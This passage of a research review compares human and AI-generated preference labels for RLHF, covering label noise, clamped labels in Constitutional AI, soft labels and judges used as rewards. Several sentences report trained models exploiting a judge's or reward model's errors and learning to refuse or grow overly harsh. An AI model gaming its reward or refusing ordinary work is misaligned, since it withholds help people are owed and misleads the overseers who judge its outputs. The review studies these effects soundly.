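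GPT-4 also judged the trained models, which weakens the plain GPT-4 result. If GPT-4's preferences differ from people's, a model that increasingly matches GPT-4's preferences will seem to keep improving. People did compare some of the models with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time. Three of the models in the table were trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method.

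| Labels and method | Human-judged win rate |
|---|---|
| Human labels, PPO | 55% |
| Human labels, best of 16 | 51% |
| One GPT-4 prompt, PPO | 50% |
| Starting model | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with flips, PPO | 43% |

The five-point difference between human and GPT-4 labels is about two standard errors, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Training on the labels designed to be most like human ones did not improve the model.

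### Why the more human-like labels trained the worse model

Dubois and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels by replacing half of them with coin tosses, which also halved the cost of labelling. On the choice curve, this is a lapse rate of 50%, so the simulated raters could favour an answer at most 75% of the time, even over gibberish. Flipping also halves the distance between every win rate and 50%, so measuring a preference between two close answers takes about four times as many labels. The 10,000 labels were therefore about as informative as 2,500 without flips.

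Human labels were noisy too, but they trained the best model, so the amount of noise can't fully explain the results. People probably disagree most on close pairs, where a wrong label does little harm, whereas random flips are equally common on close and clear pairs. Human labels also had an advantage in the final test because the judges came from the same pool of crowdworkers as the people who labelled the training pairs. Any taste they shared, such as their preference for answers with lists, counted as quality.

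Dubois and colleagues conclude that simulating human feedback faithfully trades off against training a good model. Their design can't show that noise alone causes this trade-off. The simulated raters included weaker models than GPT-4, ran at a temperature of 1 instead of zero, and in two cases were told to prefer long or short answers. GPT-4 also differed from the crowdworkers in its preferences as well as its noise.

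The penalty for moving away from the starting model also differed, with a tuned coefficient of 0.02 for human labels and 0.002 for simulated ones. Noisier labels give smaller rewards, which call for a weaker penalty, but not one ten times weaker. By the same calculation as before, a variance of 0.43 corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35, with log-odds of 0.64 instead of 0.99, which would justify lowering the penalty by about a third.

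A cleaner test would add noise to the GPT-4 labels, change nothing else and have people judge the results. The experiment that added flips to the GPT-4 prompt came close to this, but it used simulated judges instead of people.

### Random flips and flips on close pairs

If each label flips with probability ε, a win rate of p becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)·p. As long as ε is below 50%, the better answer still wins more than half the time. With enough data, a reward model can therefore learn the right order from very noisy labels, although the gaps between its scores will be too small.

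In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four preference datasets and used them to train reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They report that accuracy held up until 30–40% of the labels were wrong, while the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50%.

With 30% of labels flipped, the models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, and most combinations of model and dataset kept more than 90%. Saying the models "held up" is still a little generous, because accuracy at the low end may be not much better than guessing. If the best accuracy was 70%, for example, keeping 78.9% of it means being right about 55% of the time.

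The flips even improved calibration. On UltraFeedback, whose labels come from language models, flipping 30% of the labels reduced expected calibration error from 0.183 to 0.086. Reward models trained on the original labels were evidently overconfident, and the flips moved their probabilities towards 50%. This fits the idea that AI labels stretch the reward scale, although training on hard labels can make a network overconfident whether people or AI supplied them.

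Random flips imitate human noise poorly. In the table, about a quarter of the labels are wrong both when a perfect judge's labels are flipped uniformly and when they follow the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 1.

| True quality gap | Uniform flips: better answer wins | Inferred gap | Bradley–Terry noise: better answer wins | Inferred gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 75% | 1.10 | 55% | 0.2 |
| 1 | 75% | 1.10 | 73% | 1 |
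| 3 | 75% | 1.10 | 95% | 3 |

Uniform flips produce the same rate of wrong labels for all three gaps, whereas under Bradley–Terry noise the rate falls as the gap grows, so the labels carry information about its size. A test with uniform flips therefore shows how many wrong labels training can tolerate, but not what training would lose if noise like that of a crowd of human raters were removed.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, September 2026) used noise that depends on the gap in quality between the two answers. They treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's scores as the "true" quality of each answer. They labelled up to 300,000 pairs, either always choosing the better answer or choosing with Bradley–Terry probabilities, and trained smaller reward models on the labels. The noise changed 33.6% of the labels, so most pairs must have been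 close in quality.

With both kinds of label, the best achievable quality grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, M. This growth is slow, since √(ln M) rises by only about 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation without noise and 95.1% with it. These percentages measure how well the formula fits, not how much the noise reduced quality.

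This experiment changes the choice curve while keeping the underlying quality the same, which is almost the comparison needed. But the researchers varied how strongly they optimized the reward and looked for the best result at each dataset size, which cancels any difference in the reward's scale. The labels also came from a model, and Aouad and colleagues name human preferences and actual policy training as next steps.

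Real human inconsistency may fit neither kind of noise. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that it leaned systematically in particular directions in two datasets. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If inconsistent people only added random noise, removing them would make the averages more precise but shouldn't move them consistently one way.

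*Users as Annotators* (2025) cites studies in which noisy or inconsistent preference data significantly degraded alignment. This can happen even when a reward model keeps most of its accuracy on ordinary pairs, because it can still contain errors that a language model exploits during training, as in AlpacaFarm.

### Clamped labels in Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, used human labels for helpfulness and AI labels for harmlessness. The researchers had a problem with labels that were too certain. But when the AI judge chose an answer immediately, its token probabilities were fairly well calibrated, and using them as soft labels worked much better than using hard labels.

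When the judge reasoned first, it usually named the winner in its reasoning, so the probability that followed was close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities, raising any below 40% to 40% and lowering any above 60% to 60%. Without clamping, the trained models learned to give more extreme responses. A looser clamp, at 20% and 80%, helped only slightly. The last two findings are the researchers' impressions, not measurements.

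The clamp may have helped by shrinking the harmlessness rewards. A 99% label corresponds to a score gap of 4.60, an 80% label to 1.39 and a 60% label to only 0.41. Since all the training runs used the same settings, smaller harmlessness rewards had much the same effect as a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model. The clamp also reduced the weight of harmlessness relative to helpfulness, because the same reward model learned from both kinds of label. Either effect could have made the responses less extreme.

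Averaged over many labels, a 60% label has the same effect on the loss as a hard label that is flipped 40% of the time. The clamp was thus a stronger version of AlpacaFarm's flips, yet it seemed to help. Unlike clamping, flipping makes some labels wrong, and a network can fit those errors. A 60% label still favours the judge's choice on every pair, so clamping limits the size of the reward without adding errors.

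Long training could still make the models too harsh or make them add reassuring stock phrases to most responses. AI labels can therefore cause over-optimization even without added noise, which is another reason to doubt AlpacaFarm's finding that plain GPT-4 labels did not cause it.

Crowdworkers judged the models trained on AI harmlessness labels to be more harmless than those trained on human labels. But the comparison was biased against the human labels because the instructions had changed. The workers who produced those labels were asked to choose the more harmless response, which often rewarded evasion, while the workers who compared the final models were told to prefer responses that engaged with the question. The models trained on AI labels may have been rated more harmless because those labels matched the new instructions better, not because they were less noisy.

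### What each correction repairs

Developers can adjust AI labels in several ways before or during training, and each adjustment affects a different part of the choice curve.

| Correction | What it does | What it repairs | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | Record a probability instead of a winner | Relative sizes of the gaps, if the probabilities follow human votes | Any overconfidence of the judge |
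| Temperature scaling | Divides the judge's log-odds by a constant | Steepness (κ) | Errors in shape; verdicts of exactly 0 or 100% |
| Label smoothing or clamping | Limits how certain a label can be | Unlimited gaps from a judge that never varies | Pairs at the limit all get the same gap |
| Comparing the strength of preferences | Sets a larger gap for stronger preferences | Relative sizes of the gaps | Overall scale |
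| Ordering pairs by difficulty | Shows the network easy pairs first | Nothing in the labels | The whole curve |

Temperature scaling helps training the least of these methods, because changing the penalty has the same effect. It is more useful when different judges or kinds of question need different constants.

Soft labels help only if the judge's probabilities vary. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) reports that in standard preference datasets, the AI judge PaLM 2-L mostly gave probabilities between 95% and 100%. The researchers had to construct more closely matched pairs of answers to get a wider range.

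They then compared two ways of using soft labels in DPO. "Conservative" DPO uses the usual logistic loss and aims for the gap that matches each label. Their new method multiplies the gap inside the loss by 2p − 1, where p is the label. This factor is 0.9 for a 95% label and 0.1 for a 55% label, so close pairs have little influence. On a dataset of everyday plans, conservative DPO beat GPT-4 36% of the time, compared with 66% for ordinary DPO with hard labels and 72% for the new method.

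Conservative DPO was the best of the three methods at predicting the judge's labels, but it wrote the worst plans. This is some evidence against the view that training should reproduce the choice curve. The researchers explain that each model was tested on its single most likely answer, and a model can match the preference probabilities well without making the best answer the most likely one. The new method doesn't restore the size of the gaps either. For any label above 50%, its loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so the label affects how fast the model learns from a pair but doesn't set a gap at which learning stops.

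PaLM 2-L both labeled the training data and judged the finished models. A model that takes PaLM 2-L's preferences to an extreme will do well on such a test, even if people would find its answers exaggerated.

When a developer has only hard labels, asking annotators to compare the strength of preferences can recover some of the missing information about how strong each one is. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing an annotator two pairs of answers and asking which pair has the stronger preference. The loss then pushes the gap in the stronger pair above the gap in the weaker one. This would separate the spelling error from the dangerous medical advice, which unanimous votes can't do. When a language model answered these questions, the method improved the trained model's answers but not its accuracy at predicting preferences.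 The researchers did not test the method with human annotators.

One way to deal with unreliable labels on close pairs is to train on easier pairs first. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-RLAIF*, found that a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge matched human labels less often on pairs where people had been unsure. They therefore started training reward models on pairs with an obvious difference, made by instructing a model to write one good and one bad answer, and gradually moved to ordinary pairs.

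For the smallest model tested, GPT-4o, standing in for human raters, preferred the answers of the model trained in stages to those of the base model 93% of the time on helpfulness, compared with 86% for conventional training on AI labels. On harmlessness, the figures were 92% and 83%. Part of the gain probably comes from the labels themselves. In the easier stages, the winner is known from the instructions, so the judge cannot mislabel it. Methods that only sorted the pairs by estimated difficulty reached 86–90% on harmlessness, which suggests that the order helps too.

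### Human and AI labels on the same pairs

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) came closest to a matched comparison. The researchers had PaLM 2-L relabel the pairs of answers in existing human preference datasets. For summaries and helpful answers, the model wrote out its reasoning before choosing. For harmlessness, its prompt included two labelled examples and it chose without written reasoning. The researchers calculated soft labels from the probabilities the model assigned to "1" and "2", averaged over both orders of the answers. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on the human labels, used each to train a small language model, and had people judge the results.

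| Test | AI labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% |
| Responses rated harmless (starting model: 64%) | 88% | 76% |

In direct comparisons, people preferred the model trained on AI labels to the one trained on human labels 50% of the time for summaries and 52% for helpful answers. Neither result differs significantly from an even split. Training on both AI and human labels did not improve on training with human labels alone.

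The two choice curves could have differed even though the results were equal. The human labels recorded only a winner, while the AI labels were probabilities, so the label format changed along with the rater. If the AI labels were less noisy, that could also have offset any harm from the judge's different preferences. Comparing the finished models wouldn't show whether the judge's rewards were larger than the human ones.

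Lee and colleagues note that their judge matched 78% of human labels on summaries, slightly above the 73–77% agreement among people in an earlier study. Their test included only pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, which favours the judge.

Label quality affects the trained model, but less than one would expect from the agreement figures alone. In the same experiment, a much smaller judge matched only 62.7% of the human labels, but people still preferred summaries from the model trained on its labels to the starting model's 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large judge. The difference was not statistically significant. In another test, however, of two models, the one trained on labels that matched people's more often did significantly better.

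### Using the judge itself as the reward

A developer can have the judge score each answer during training instead of fitting a reward model, which also avoids assuming a logistic curve. Lee and colleagues had a judge rate answers from 1 to 10, averaged the possible ratings weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, and rescaled the result to between −1 and 1. In 60% of comparisons, people preferred summaries from the model trained this way to summaries from a model trained with the same small judge's pairwise labels.

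The researchers suggest that a separate reward model loses information and becomes outdated as the language model changes. Either problem could explain the gain without any difference in noise. With this method, the size of the reward depends on how the judge spreads its scores, which may be unrelated to how often people would prefer one answer to another.

Averaging the ratings by probability matters because single scores are often too coarse. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 gave identical scores in 67% of comparisons between answers to the same question. Choosing the best of four answers by these scores captured only 21% of the improvement possible with perfect selection. When GPT-5 compared the tied answers directly, it was right on 66.3% of the pairs with the smallest quality gaps and 94.1% of those with the largest. Its judgments therefore depended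 on the quality gap, but the tied scores didn't reflect this. The study did not train a model on either the scores or the direct comparisons.

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes training with pairwise verdicts as the reward. A model trained with a judge that didn't reason before choosing learned to exploit the judge's errors, while one trained with a reasoning judge scored well under a separate "gold-standard" judge. Because the reasoning judge was also more accurate, the comparison doesn't show whether its choice curve mattered. A high score from the gold-standard judge also doesn't guarantee that people would agree.

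*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when judges share a doubt, a model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse. It also reports that using several judges together doesn't fix this, as the formula for averaging predicts.

Human checks of models trained this way are rare and small. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), the majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% of comparisons and its starting point in 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained model in 50.7% and the starting point in 8.7%, with many more ties. Excluding ties, people preferred the trained model 85% of the time and the AI judges 83%, so the trained model's higher win rate with the AI judges came from their calling fewer ties. The annotators were not experts, and the researchers treat the test only as a rough check.

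Other recent experiments compare AI sources with each other. In *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025), training on pairs chosen by GPT-4o raised a model's score on AlignBench, a Chinese-language test set, from 7.20 to 7.40. Training on pairs chosen by a specially trained 32-billion-parameter judge raised it to 7.60, even though GPT-4o did the grading. Each judge picked its own best and worst answers from 16 candidates, so the two training sets contained different pairs as well as different labels. *RightDiff* (2026) trains the same model on preferences from several sources, all of them reward models or AI judges.

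None of these experiments isolates the choice curve. Lee and colleagues used the same pairs for human and AI raters but did not match the raters' tastes or the label format. Aouad and colleagues isolated the noise but used no human labels. A researcher could isolate the noise using human labels by collecting many votes on each pair, then training one model on labels drawn in proportion to those votes and another on labels that always name the majority's choice. Both sets of labels would favour the same answers and differ only in noise. The researcher could train each model with the same penalty, and again with rescaled rewards, to test whether a change of scale removes the difference between the models.

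Such tests are scarce in large part because they are expensive. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) acknowledges that the strongest test of a judge would be to train a separate model with it. Because that requires several full training runs, the researchers instead had each judge pick the best of eight answers in a knockout tournament. The result depends only on which answer wins each comparison, so it can't show whether a judge exaggerates how much better the winner is.
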